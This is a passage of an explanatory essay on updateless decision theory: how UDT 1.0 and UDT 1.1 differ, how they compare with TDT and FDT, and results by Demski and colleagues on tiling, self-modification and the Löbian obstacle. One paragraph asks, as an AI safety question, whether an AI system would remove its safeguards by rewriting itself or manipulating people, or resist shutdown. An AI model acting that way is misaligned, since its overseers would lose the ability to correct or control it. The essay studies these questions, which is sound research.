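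Suppose copy 2 would choose A if copy 1 did. The letters are interchangeable, so copy 2 would choose B if copy 1 did. The agent then expects the copies to choose the same letter whichever one it picks, so both letters look worthless.

Suppose instead that copy 2 would choose B if copy 1 chose A. For the same reason, it would choose A if copy 1 chose B. Either letter then appears to earn the full $20, so copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

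Treating the two choices as independent doesn't help. If each copy thinks the other will choose A with probability q, then A is worth 20(1 − q) and B is worth 20q. Both copies make the same comparison and choose the same letter. They would do better to toss coins, but would still match half the time and average only $5 each.

### Choosing the mapping

In UDT 1.1, the agent puts its input aside at first. It goes through every mapping from inputs to outputs that it could implement, works out the consequences of each, and picks the best. Only then does it look up what that mapping prescribes for the input it received. In Dai's problem, there are four mappings:

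| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two mappings tie for best, so the agent needs a rule for breaking ties, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. That rule picks the mapping that gives A for "1" and B for "2", so copy 1 returns A. Copy 2 runs the same code, so it picks the same mapping and returns B.

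This works only if the tie-breaking rule ignores the copy's own number. If each copy preferred the mapping that assigned A to its own number, copy 1 would pick the third row and copy 2 the fourth, and both would return A.

In the notation used for UDT 1.0, the new rule is

π* = argmax over π of E_p(u | π* = π),

and on observing o the agent does π*(o). It still takes the average under the prior. The difference is that it now supposes a complete policy where UDT 1.0 supposes a single policy-point, π*(o) = a. Both definitions look circular, because π* appears on both sides. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain that the π* inside the expectation is only the agent's own symbol for its policy.

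McAllister describes the same change in terms of the mathematical intuition. M(X, Y, E) becomes M(f, E), the probability of the execution histories E if the algorithm implemented the mapping f. The expected utility calculation then doesn't involve the current input, so the agent can do it once, remember the best mapping and look up its answers from then on.

UDT 1.1 still needs logical counterfactuals, but the agent no longer has to work out what its answer to "1" implies about its answer to "2", because each input-output mapping specifies both answers.

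### Red and green buttons

UDT 1.0 needs more than a better way of breaking ties like the one in Dai's problem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport give an example with a single best policy. An experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the choice. She tells it that this is the second time and asks it to choose again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these payoffs on both occasions.

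Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent on its second try thinks there is a probability r that it presses red on the first. Pressing red is worth 5r dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − r), so it presses red if r is greater than 2/3. If r is 0.8, red is worth $4 and green $2. If the agent is this pessimistic on both tries, it presses red twice and gets $5. Its pessimism is accurate, so it has no false belief to correct.

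A UDT 1.1 agent compares $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and $0 for either mixture, and presses green both times.

UDT 1.0 goes wrong here because the agent treats its other choice as more or less fixed. A belief in logical correlation can correct this. If the agent thought its two choices would match with probability c whichever colour it pressed, green would be worth 10c and red 5c, so it would press green. Such a belief didn't help the numbered copies, however, and nothing in UDT 1.0 ensures that the agent has it. If the experimenter didn't mention that it was the second time, the two occasions would look identical. As Demski and colleagues note, UDT 1.0 would then press green every time, because it would be filling in just one policy-point.

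The same thing can happen without copies or amnesia. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. She also works out what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. A UDT 1.0 agent takes the $10 if it is more than two-thirds sure that it would have done so after the other result.

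### McAllister's objection

In the discussion of Dai's problem, McAllister argued that UDT 1.0 could solve it with the right mathematical intuition. Suppose copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will return B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will return A whatever copy 2 does. Copy 1 then chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and both predictions are correct. Dai never specified the mathematical intuition, so an agent with this one still counts as a UDT 1.0 agent.

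Nesov called this cheating. Someone who can pick the intuition to suit the problem can make the agent take any action, including the worst one.

McAllister responded with three conditions that don't mention the correct answer. The intuition should assign certainty to one history for each output. It should also correctly predict the utility that the agent actually gets, and what would happen if someone intervened to change the program's output on one input but not on the other. Under the first condition, there are 16 possible intuitions for Dai's problem. McAllister checked them all and found that every one that met all three conditions would win. Two meet them, one for each of the winning mappings.

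However, the same conditions allow an agent to press the red button. Suppose its intuition assigns probability 1 to the other press being red, whatever the agent does now. The agent presses red twice and gets the $5 it expected. It is also right that changing only one press to green would have left it with nothing, so its intuition meets all the conditions. McAllister was not optimistic that his conditions would be enough in general.

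Nesov also objected to the first condition, because an intuition is supposed to be a general procedure for estimating mathematical facts, not something a designer adjusts for each game. If that procedure can't determine which of the two winning mappings the agent implements, it should be uncertain, though he allowed that it might lean slightly towards one of them, which could be enough. McAllister's designer would also have to choose between the two surviving intuitions, perhaps alphabetically, whereas UDT 1.1 makes this choice within the algorithm.

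Dai told other commenters that they were missing the point of his example. He had given one way to choose the right letters, and he was asking whether an agent could choose them by considering logical correlation alone. McAllister's winning intuitions don't show that it can, since they already contain the information that copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

### Local and global optima

We can think of the agent at each observation as a separate player in a game. These players all have the same prior and the same utility function, so they have no conflict of interest. If they updated, each would care only about the worlds that fit its own observation, and they could disagree. UDT 1.0 has each player choose the best move given what it expects of the others, while UDT 1.1 chooses all the moves together.

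A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves in which no player can do better by changing only its own move. The best policy is always an equilibrium, because changing one entry can't improve it, but worse policies can be equilibria too. With the buttons, pressing red twice is an equilibrium, since changing either press to green reduces the payoff from $5 to nothing. It is a local optimum, and the agent can reach the global optimum only by changing both presses at once. Similarly, if everyone in a country drives on the left, no driver should switch to the right on her own, even if the country would be better off switching.

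Dai's numbered copies fail for a different reason. They can't tell which of the two winning mappings they are supposed to follow. Those mappings are the only equilibria in which neither copy randomises. If both copies choose A, for example, either would gain by switching to B.

One commenter on a later post thinks of both UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 as searching for proofs, and rejects the idea that UDT 1.1 is about selecting a better equilibrium. He imagines an experimenter who tells each of two players which of two buttons to press. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and otherwise they win nothing. The only equilibrium is for both to obey. A UDT 1.0 player who hears "press 1" looks for a proof of what will happen if everyone who hears "press 1" obeys. But the payoff also depends on what players do when they hear "press 2", so the player has no easy proof to find. UDT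 1.1 can prove that a policy of always obeying is worth $500.

Another commenter replied that a player who reasons with probabilities should obey anyway, unless she thinks that obeying makes the other player less likely to obey. If the other player's choice is held fixed, obeying gains her at least $100. So UDT 1.1 might improve on an equilibrium that UDT 1.0 would reach, or it might reach one that UDT 1.0 couldn't. We can't say in general which it does without a full account of the mathematical intuition.

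The two versions agree whenever the best answer to each observation is the same regardless of the agent's other answers. This is true of the exam, the urn and the transparent boxes. They also agree if the agent can make only one observation, as in the prisoner's dilemma between identical copies, because a policy is then just one action. (To prove a theorem about UDT 1.0, Demski and colleagues rule out cases like the buttons with an assumption they call Policy Coordination.)

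### The number of policies

The drawback of UDT 1.1 is the size of the search. If an observation is a string of n bits, there are 2ⁿ possible observations. With two actions available after each, the number of policies is

2^(2ⁿ).

For n = 1, there are 4 policies, as in Dai's problem. For n = 3 there are 256, and for n = 5 there are more than four billion. For n = 10, there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even a simple camera would give an agent far more than ten bits. A UDT 1.0 agent that has made its observation compares just two actions, although its intuition may need a lot of computation to evaluate them.

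No shortcut works in every environment. For any policy, we can describe an environment that rewards the agent only if it follows exactly that policy in every conceivable situation. If the agent might be in any of these environments, it can't rule out a policy without evaluating it.

Describing an unrestricted environment is about as hard as finding the best policy, since every policy could have different consequences. UDT 1.1 assumes that the agent's prior contains all of this information from the start, which is a large part of why Demski and Garrabrant warned that UDT makes sense only for an agent that can foresee every situation. Demski and colleagues point out that a policy can be written as a table only if the number of observations is finite. They also prefer UDT 1.0 because a UDT 1.1 agent settles everything in advance and so has no later decisions to trust.

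### Approximating the best policy

In 2024, a series of posts on LessWrong proposed UDT1.01, which is meant to get some of the benefits of UDT 1.1 through calculations about one situation at a time. It is initially designed only for environments where small changes to the agent's behaviour in one situation have proportional effects elsewhere.

The agent then needs to know only how a change in its behaviour in one situation affects each of the others, rather than what every policy would lead to. In the same way, a table of m × n entries completely describes a linear function from m numbers to n numbers. Suppose the agent receives ten one-bit observations in a row and has two actions to choose from each time. According to the estimate in the posts, describing this environment takes about 2²² numbers (roughly four million). A full list of what every policy leads to would have more than 10³⁰⁸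 entries.

The agent can simplify further by tracking only how its behaviour in each possible future situation affects its current expected utility. This takes about 2,000 numbers in the same example, ignoring constant factors. The agent doesn't need to know exactly how the benefit comes about. For example, someone may learn that she tends to do well if she never reveals secrets, even when revealing one looks like a good idea, without knowing which occasions she benefits from.

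When a UDT1.01 agent has to act, it adds up several kinds of effects:

- what the action causes from now on;
- how being disposed to take it changed the chance of getting into this situation, as with the hitchhiker whose driver rescues only people who will pay;
- what it brings about in worlds where the agent observed something else, as with the $100 on tails;
- a correction for cases where an earlier stage of the agent expected later stages to misjudge the value of an early commitment.

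The agent assesses effects in other worlds using the beliefs of its most recent earlier stage that didn't yet know which way things would go. An older stage would have less information, and a newer one would already have dismissed those worlds. The agent weighs these effects against one another, so it isn't absolutely bound by what its earlier self would have wanted. For example, it may abandon a policy that was worth following when a life was at stake if it discovers that the whole world is at stake.

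This makes the calculation much smaller, but a linear approximation can't by itself escape a local optimum. In the button problem, let g and h be the probabilities that the agent presses green on the first and second tries. Its expected payoff is

10gh + 5(1 − g)(1 − h),

and a small increase in g changes this at a rate of 15h − 5. The change is an improvement only if h is greater than 1/3, which is the UDT 1.0 threshold again. An agent that expects to press red on the other occasion will still see any small shift towards green as a loss.

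The amount of calculation also continues to grow exponentially with the number of observations. It would grow much more slowly if the agent could group similar situations together, but the posts' author had no principled way of doing this. (UDT2, another proposal, concerns what an agent with limited computing time should ignore.)

### Agents with different preferences

UDT 1.1 succeeds with the numbered copies because they have the same code and preferences. Dai saw that relying on this was a serious limitation. He had hoped that agents with different preferences might reach a good and fair outcome if each pursued its own goals while taking logical correlations into account. But if correlations weren't enough to coordinate an agent with its own copy, he thought the problem of coordinating agents with different preferences might have no solution.

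He later described a harder version, in which two agents are identical except for what they want. Each chooses C or D, and neither can randomise. Their payoffs, with the first agent's listed first, are:

| | Second agent plays C | Second agent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| First agent plays C | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| First agent plays D | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

Both agents would prefer either of the unequal outcomes to getting nothing. But if each chose its favourite policy for the pair, as though it controlled both moves, the first would assign D to itself and C to the other, and the second would do the reverse. Both would then play D and get a payoff of 0. Dai saw no principled way for them to choose between the two unequal outcomes.

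Nesov explained that the numbered copies can coordinate more easily because they are a single agent before they see their numbers, and that agent's choice of policy controls what both of them do. Two agents that have never had anything in common can face the same coordination problem without that shared starting point. Dai suggested that it might be necessary to work from the top down, first specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences and then finding out how to get them to join.

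### Timeless and functional decision theory

Dai suspected that Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) had the same bug as UDT 1.0, but he didn't understand it well enough to be sure. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) describes a decision algorithm as taking a causal network that represents the problem and returning one of the possible actions. It traces TDT to Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", the idea that players who know they reason alike should expect to reach the same answer. A TDT agent considers what would follow if the computation behind its choice had a different output. It is usually understood to update on its observations, which is consistent with Yudkowsky listing counterfactual mugging among the problems he couldn't solve.

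Functional decision theory (FDT) is a less clear case. In the main equation of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the agent chooses its decision function's output for the current observation, as in UDT 1.0. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* reads the equation the same way, but warns against concluding from this that FDT updates. A CDT agent conditions on a new observation, whereas an FDT agent changes which of its function's outputs it is choosing.

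FDT as published lacks Dai's 2010 change, but its inventors, Yudkowsky and Soares, say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses among whole policies, as Dai proposed. They say the difference matters in some problems with several agents, though in none that they discuss.

Choosing a whole policy is not enough if the agent still updates. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has conditioned on heads can compare complete policies, but it will still refuse to pay, because every policy that pays costs it $10 in all the worlds it still considers possible.

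Whether a theory updates can also matter more than how it handles counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent with large investments and a 0.4% chance of losing $150 million in a scandal. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. He then sends a message asking for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because given the message, paying means there is no scandal. But paying can't prevent a scandal, and a policy of paying makes the agent a target in the 99.6% of cases where there isn't one. Under the prior, that policy costs $100.2 million on average, while a policy of refusing costs $0.6 million. An agent that conditions on its policy without updating therefore refuses, even though it uses the same kind of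 conditional probability as EDT.

The mechanised-graphs paper calls this approach updateless EDT and suggests it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. The two seem to disagree only in problems that philosophers consider questionable, such as the smoking lesion, where an agent might treat its own policy of smoking as evidence that it has the lesion. Read literally, the formula for UDT 1.1 is the same as updateless EDT. But Dai meant the agent to consider the logical consequences of its algorithm's output, which don't include the lesion. Neither UDT nor FDT has a complete formal definition, so it is hard to say how much they differ. According to Soares, Dai doesn't endorse FDT's use of causal-style graphs and hopes ordinary conditioning will work once there is a good theory of logical uncertainty.

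| Theory | What the agent optimizes | Does it update? | How it handles counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.0 | Its action for the current observation | No | Conditions the prior on π*(o) = a |
| UDT 1.1 | Its whole policy | No | Conditions the prior on π* = π |
| TDT | Its current action, as the output of a computation | Yes, as usually understood | Sets the computation's output in a causal network |
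| FDT, published equation | Its function's output for the current observation | No | Sets that output in a graph of causal and logical connections |
| FDT, preferred version | Its whole policy | No | Needs the same kind of graph, but considers policies |

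## Why UDT 1.1 is said to fail the Vingean principle

A UDT 1.1 agent uses its prior to choose its whole policy, so it should never need to restrict its later choices. Demski and colleagues have proved a version of this claim, but they find the theorem unsatisfying because an agent that has already settled all its later actions makes no later decisions that it could trust.

### Trust between stages of an agent

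Demski and colleagues divide an agent into "agent-moments", each of which makes a single decision. Suppose one agent-moment, the trustor, can modify another, the trustee. The trustor trusts the trustee if it doesn't prefer to make any of the available modifications, so trust depends on which modifications are available. For example, a student might let herself choose an essay topic tomorrow but still lock away her phone tonight.

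A property of an agent tiles if the agent's earlier stages trust its later stages, even when the earlier stages could modify the later ones in ways that would remove the property. The name comes from floor tiles, which repeat the same pattern. CDT doesn't tile, because a CDT agent will pay to stop itself from following CDT later, as with the contract in Newcomb's problem.

A desirable property rarely tiles by itself. Suppose an agent keeps its promises only because it checks its diary every morning. If it has no reason to preserve that habit, a later stage of the agent may drop it and start breaking promises. To show that promise-keeping tiles, one must therefore also show that diary-checking does.

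Demski and colleagues are mainly interested in AI safety. They want to know whether an AI system with safeguards would be motivated to remove them, either by rewriting itself or by manipulating people. The trustor and the trustee can also be different agents. If a human is the trustor and an AI system is the trustee, the question is whether people would have reason to wish they had built it differently. If the AI system is the trustor, the question becomes whether it would let people make their own decisions, including a decision to shut it down. Demski and colleagues warn that tiling theorems are far from providing a basis for practical advice on these questions.

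### Trusting a better chess player

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) introduced tiling agents as a model of self-modification. These agents approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals. Demski and colleagues credit the same paper with the Vingean principle, which requires a tiling result to allow for a trustor that can't predict what the trustee will do.

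The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *Vingean Reflection*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper by Fallenstein and Soares, applies it to machines that improve themselves. The main argument, given in MIRI's *New report* (2015), is that an agent must reason abstractly about its smarter successors, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are.

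*Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the online reference site Arbital, uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. To build a player better than themselves, its programmers had to give up the ability to predict its exact moves. But as a chess program improves, its programmers can become more confident that it will win while becoming less sure of its next move.

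Like the programmers, an agent that builds a successor has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. According to Arbital, the successor's observations, thoughts and actions should therefore appear in a formal model only inside quantifiers, which are expressions such as "for every action". The agent may prove that every action its successor takes will be safe, but it shouldn't have to check them one by one.

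A reader of the Arbital entry objects that we could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program with pencil and paper. This would take an extremely long time, but the objection is fair because the principle applies only to agents with limited time to think.

The standard theory of rational choice usually assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if such an agent knows its future actions will be rational, it also knows which policy it will follow. The theory therefore can't represent an agent that knows its successor will choose well but doesn't know what the successor will choose. Fallenstein and Soares consider this a failing of expected utility maximization in general, so it isn't peculiar to UDT.

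### The Löbian obstacle

Researchers first studied tiling with agents that act on proofs, because a proof can establish something about all of a successor's actions at once. Löb's theorem was an obstacle for these agents, as it was in the five-and-ten problem.

Suppose an agent wants to prevent a reservoir from overflowing. It takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T such as Peano arithmetic, that the action will prevent an overflow. It considers building a successor to run the sluice gates, which will have the same goal and follow the same rule, also using T. Let b be any action the successor might take, and let S_b be the sentence "if the successor does b, the reservoir will not overflow". As before, □ means "T proves".

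1. The first agent knows the successor's code, so it can prove that the successor will do b only if T proves S_b.
2. To approve the successor, it must prove that whatever the successor does, the reservoir won't overflow. It therefore needs S_b for every b.
3. The natural way to get from what it knows to what it needs is to prove □S_b → S_b, which amounts to "if T proves that b is safe, b is safe".
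4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □S_b → S_b only if it proves S_b itself.
5. So the agent can use this argument only for actions that it could already have proved safe one by one.

The last step defeats the purpose of the successor, which was meant to find and check actions that the first agent hadn't considered. The first agent can't justify ignoring dangerous actions by proving that the successor will never find a proof that they are safe. To prove in T that no such proof exists, the agent would have to prove that T is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. If T is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

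*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes delegation from the easier problem of approving a single action. When an agent delegates, it must vouch in advance for every judgement that the second agent might make. An agent that acts only on proofs can't do this even for its own current reasoning, so it has the same difficulty justifying its own continued operation as it does trusting a successor.

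A stronger formal system helps, but only for a limited number of successors. Let T₁ be T together with the assumption that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, because the added assumption justifies step 3. But that successor can't approve another that uses T. If the first agent adds ten such assumptions, one on top of another, it can approve a line of ten successors, each with a weaker system than the last. The line ends there, so the pattern doesn't tile.

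The problem also arises outside arithmetic. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on logics of knowledge and belief that become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences about what they know or believe. One usual assumption is that whatever an agent knows is true (□P → P for every P, where □ now means "the agent knows"). If the agent knows this assumption too, and Löb's theorem applies to its knowledge, it knows every sentence, including the false ones. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this result.

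Trusting successors without a proof can also go wrong. In the procrastination paradox, an agent wants to post a letter but doesn't mind when. Each morning it can post the letter itself or leave the task to tomorrow's stage, which it trusts to make sure the letter gets posted. It leaves the task, and every later stage reasons the same way, so the letter never goes out. Demski and Garrabrant think a good theory of trust has to avoid both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle. They noted in 2019 that the existing results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome instead of the best.

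Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that maximises expected utility only needs to expect that leaving its successor alone will turn out at least as well as changing it, and doesn't need a proof that the successor is safe. But Armstrong didn't prove that any such agent tiles, and Demski and colleagues set out to find tiling results for UDT.

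### What counts as modifying oneself

In the formalism of Demski and colleagues, some actions are self-modifying and force particular entries into the agent's policy. For example, the action "install a rule to pay on heads" forces the policy-point that pairs "heads" with "pay".

Every self-modifying action *a* has a harmless double, written *â*, which looks exactly the same from outside. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to, by holding the iron in the same places for the same length of time without changing its circuits.

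We can use these doubles to rewrite any policy so that it no longer contains self-modification. Suppose the policy π prescribes the self-modifying action a on observing o. We replace a with â and then write in by hand whatever changes a would have made. The result is

elim(π, o, a)(o′) =

- â, if o′ is o
- a′, if a would have forced the response a′ to o′
- π(o′), for any other observation.

If the new policy still contains a self-modifying action, we repeat the step. Once none is left, we have the effective policy, eff(π), which behaves outwardly just as π would have.

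This procedure doesn't work for every set of actions. If two actions each reinstate the other, the rewriting never stops. If two actions force different responses to the same observation, the result depends on which we eliminate first. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that the effective policy always exists and is unique. They also assume that a modification is certain to work and that it forces fixed responses that don't depend on the current policy. They don't represent time explicitly, so when we set up the problem, we have to leave out any action that would rewrite something the agent has already done.

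### The theorem for UDT 1.1

A theorem about tiling needs some assumption of fairness, since otherwise the environment could simply punish agents that tile. Demski and colleagues think it would be fair to punish an agent for walking east, because it can walk another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++. Their formal version is called Policy Fairness. If two policies have the same effective policy, they must have the same expected utility:

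if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E_p(u | π* = π₁) = E_p(u | π* = π₂).

The expectation uses the agent's prior, so this assumption concerns what the agent believes. An agent that wrongly suspected Omega of rewarding real rewiring would violate it even in a fair world.

Theorem 1 is that, given Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The proof is short:

1. Take any self-modifying policy π. Its effective policy, eff(π), contains no self-modification.
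2. There is therefore nothing in eff(π) to eliminate, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
3. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy. By Policy Fairness, they have the same expected utility.
4. For every self-modifying policy, then, there is one without self-modification that is just as good.

The proof uses only half of the fairness assumption, namely that self-modification never has hidden benefits. If it had hidden drawbacks, such as a risk of damaging the agent's circuits, the agent would still have no reason to modify itself.

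### Installing a rule before the coin toss

To see what the theorem implies, suppose the agent hears about counterfactual mugging before Omega tosses the coin. It can install a rule that makes it pay on heads, pretend to install the rule, or do nothing. To keep the example small, let its later observation be just "heads", whatever it did earlier. It then has six policies:

| Before the toss | On heads | Effective policy | Expected payoff |
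|---|---|---|---|
| Install the rule | Pay | Pretend, then pay | $45 |
| Install the rule | Refuse | Pretend, then pay | $45 |
| Pretend | Pay | Pretend, then pay | $45 |
| Pretend | Refuse | Pretend, then refuse | $0 |
| Do nothing | Pay | Do nothing, then pay | $45 |
| Do nothing | Refuse | Do nothing, then refuse | $0 |

In the second row, the agent has a policy of refusing, but the rule overrides it, so the agent pays after all.

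A CDT agent knows that it will refuse to pay on heads unless it installs the rule, so it expects to gain nothing from pretending to install it or from doing nothing. If it installs the rule, it will pay on heads, and Omega will foresee this. Installing is therefore worth $45, and the agent should be willing to spend almost that much on it. It can see that "pretend, then pay" is also worth $45, but it can't rely on its later self to pay.

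A UDT 1.1 agent compares all six rows and finds four tied at $45, three of which end with the agent paying by its own choice. It has nothing to gain from installing the rule. But the theorem rules out only a strict preference for installing it, so the agent would still install the rule if its method of breaking ties favoured the first row.

A small unfairness would break the tie. Suppose Omega inspects the agent's code and adds $1 if it finds the rule there. Installing the rule is then worth $46 and "pretend, then pay" is worth $45, so the UDT 1.1 agent modifies itself. Policy Fairness excludes this case because the extra $1 depends on how the agent comes to pay, not on what it does.

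The calculation also assumes that the agent will carry out its whole chosen policy. An agent that compares complete policies but still updates would rank the six as in the table before the toss, and the proof of Theorem 1 would apply to that ranking. But it would refuse once it saw heads, and if it foresaw this, it would want to install the rule. A UDT 1.1 agent doesn't change its mind, because it uses the same prior each time and breaks ties in the same way.

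### Where the trust has gone

Demski and colleagues object that UDT 1.1 chooses the entire policy in a single maximization, so there is no separate later decision for the agent to trust. It makes no difference whether the agent saves its policy or recalculates it after each observation, because if it recalculates on seeing heads, it starts from the same prior and gets the same answer. When the agent first chooses its policy, it doesn't need to consider whether its later reasoning will be any good, because that reasoning adds nothing new.

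Before the game began, a UDT 1.1 chess player would choose a reply to every position it might face, so it would know exactly what it was going to play in each. Deep Blue's programmers instead chose a method of searching for good moves that would run during the game. They had reason to trust it because of how it searched, without needing to know which moves it would find.

A UDT 1.1 agent fails the Vingean principle in a literal sense. The principle requires trust to rest on general properties of the later stage, but the agent has a complete table of what that stage will do. The agent still can't predict everything that will happen. For example, it knows exactly how it will respond if Omega's coin lands heads, but it doesn't know how the coin will land.

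Demski and colleagues also consider the single maximization unrealistic. They don't think anyone could build a powerful agent that fixed all its responses in one computation, and the large number of policies supports their view. Real agents have to do some new work when they face a situation. UDT 1.0 seems more promising to them because it considers one policy-point at a time and can be uncertain about how it will choose the others.

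Theorem 1 still has content, because CDT fails the same test. The CDT agent in the example can predict its later self perfectly, and it wants to install the rule because it knows that it will refuse. An agent can therefore distrust its successor either because it foresees what the successor will do and disapproves, or because it can't foresee what the successor will do. The theorem shows that UDT 1.1 removes the first reason in fair problems, but it doesn't help with the second, which is what the Vingean principle is about.

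### UDT 1.1 as a standard

One can accept all of this and still defend UDT 1.1 as a description of the best choice, not as a way of building an agent. Soares and Fallenstein take this view of decision theory in general. They want a precisely defined process that identifies the best available decision from a description of the problem. It "could not be *run*, of course", they write, but defining it would show that we understood what we were trying to approximate. Someone who can't say what the best decision is even in theory is probably not ready to design shortcuts for finding it. They wrote this in 2014 and were not answering the criticism of Theorem 1.

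On this view, it is no objection to UDT 1.1 that it would take too long to compute, or that an ideal agent would know its own future responses. The Vingean principle is about agents whose successors can work out things that they can't. An agent with unlimited computing power has no such successors, because its later stages know more about how the coin landed but are no better at thinking.

But people study tiling to learn when a limited agent should leave its successors alone. They can't learn that from the standard, and may even be misled by it. An ordinary chess player might do well to adopt a rule such as "don't bring out the queen early" and stick to it. An ideal player would gain nothing from the rule, because it would already bring the queen out early only when that was the best move. Similarly, a limited agent knows that it makes mistakes, which can give it good reasons to modify itself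 that an ideal agent lacks.

An approximation to UDT 1.1 would also bring back the question of whether an agent can trust its later decisions. A comment on *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, a discussion on a mirror of LessWrong, suggests that an updateless procedure on a real computer would be something like "a policy which is continuously optimized". Suppose the agent has one policy at nine o'clock and a revised one at noon. At nine, it doesn't know what the revisions will be, so it has to decide whether to allow them by judging the process that will produce them.

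### Choosing a program that will think later

A different defence is that a policy can be a program rather than a table. An agent could choose among programs such as "when you see the position, search for an hour and play the best move you find". It would then settle its policy in advance but leave most of the thinking until later, as Deep Blue's programmers did.

There are also far fewer short programs than tables. With ten-bit observations and two actions, there are about 10³⁰⁸ tables but only about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of at most 100 bits. Those are still too many programs to try one at a time, but an agent could consider only a few sensible designs.

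This would change nothing for a logically omniscient agent, because knowing a program would mean knowing all its outputs. A limited agent can know a program without knowing what the program will output, so it can satisfy the Vingean principle. However, Theorem 1 may no longer apply to such an agent.

Suppose that if the coin lands heads, the agent's current program will do a very long calculation, then pay if the result is even and refuse if it is odd. The result is in fact even, so the program will pay. But the agent has no time to do the calculation before the toss, and it gives even and odd results a probability of 0.5 each. The agent therefore values keeping the program at 0.5 × $45 + 0.5 × $0 = $22.50 and installing a plain rule to pay on heads at $45, so it strictly prefers to modify itself.

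If we ignore the difference between pretending to install the rule and doing nothing, the two options have the same effective policy, because the agent pays on heads either way. Policy Fairness would require the agent to value them equally, but the agent doesn't, because it doesn't know that their effective policies are the same. The assumption fails only because the agent hasn't finished thinking, not because Omega has treated it unfairly or because it has a false belief about how the game works.

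Installing the rule is sensible here because the calculation has nothing to do with whether paying is worthwhile. If the calculation would instead show whether the coin was weighted heavily towards heads, the agent might do better to leave its program alone and let its later self do it. To distinguish these cases, the agent has to judge how useful a calculation will be before it knows the result. The Vingean principle calls for this kind of judgement, but the proof of Theorem 1 doesn't involve it.

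Some people doubt that this needs a special theory of trust. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* accepts that reasoning under logical uncertainty raises open philosophical questions, but questions whether stable self-improvement is an especially important problem for AI safety. It predicts that a human-level reasoner will handle self-improvement correctly as a special case of making decisions under logical uncertainty. In that case, researchers would probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or could safely leave it to such a system. This prediction is unproven, but it fits the example of the long calculation, because an agent that could put a sensible value on a calculation it hadn't yet done would know whether to install the rule.

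## How a UDT 1.0 agent can trust its later decisions

Demski and colleagues return to UDT 1.0 because its agent fills in one policy-point at a time, so it still has later decisions to trust or distrust. This is also closer to how people plan. Demski and Garrabrant describe people as working things out to some level of detail and trusting their future selves with the rest.

But an agent that is unsure what it will do may have a good reason to tie its own hands. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent hears about counterfactual mugging before Omega tosses the coin. As before, it can install a rule that makes it pay on heads, pretend to install the rule, or do nothing. It thinks that if it leaves itself alone, there is a 90% chance that it would pay. Its options are then worth:

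- Install the rule: $45
- Pretend, or do nothing: 0.9 × $45 + 0.1 × $0 = $40.50

The agent strictly prefers to modify itself, and would spend up to $4.50 to do so, because it isn't sure that it will later choose to pay. Paying by its own later choice would also be worth $45. A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore has to assume something that rules out this kind of doubt.

### Assuming that the agent's choices fit together

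Some problems give a UDT 1.0 agent a good reason to change how it will decide later. In the problem with the red and green buttons, two greens pay more than two reds, and a mixture pays nothing. Suppose the agent thinks it is 80% likely to press red on the second try. On the first try, we give it the extra option of pressing green and installing a rule that makes it press green again. This option is worth $10, while its best option without the rule, pressing red, is worth $4. The agent therefore installs the rule and gets the same $10 that a UDT 1.1 agent would have got by choosing both presses together.

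Demski and colleagues exclude such cases with an assumption they call Policy Coordination. Let π₀ be the policy that the agent actually ends up with. For any policy π,

if E_p(u | π* = π) ≥ E_p(u | π* = π₀),

then E_p(u | π*(o) = π(o)) ≥ E_p(u | π*(o) = π₀(o)) for every observation o.

In words, if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each action in it must look at least as good when the agent considers that action alone. The pessimistic agent with the buttons violates this condition, because two greens are better than two reds but a single green looks worse than a single red.

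Theorem 2 is that, given Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that on observing o, the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action m to everything else it could do without modifying itself. It therefore takes m, so π₀(o) = m.
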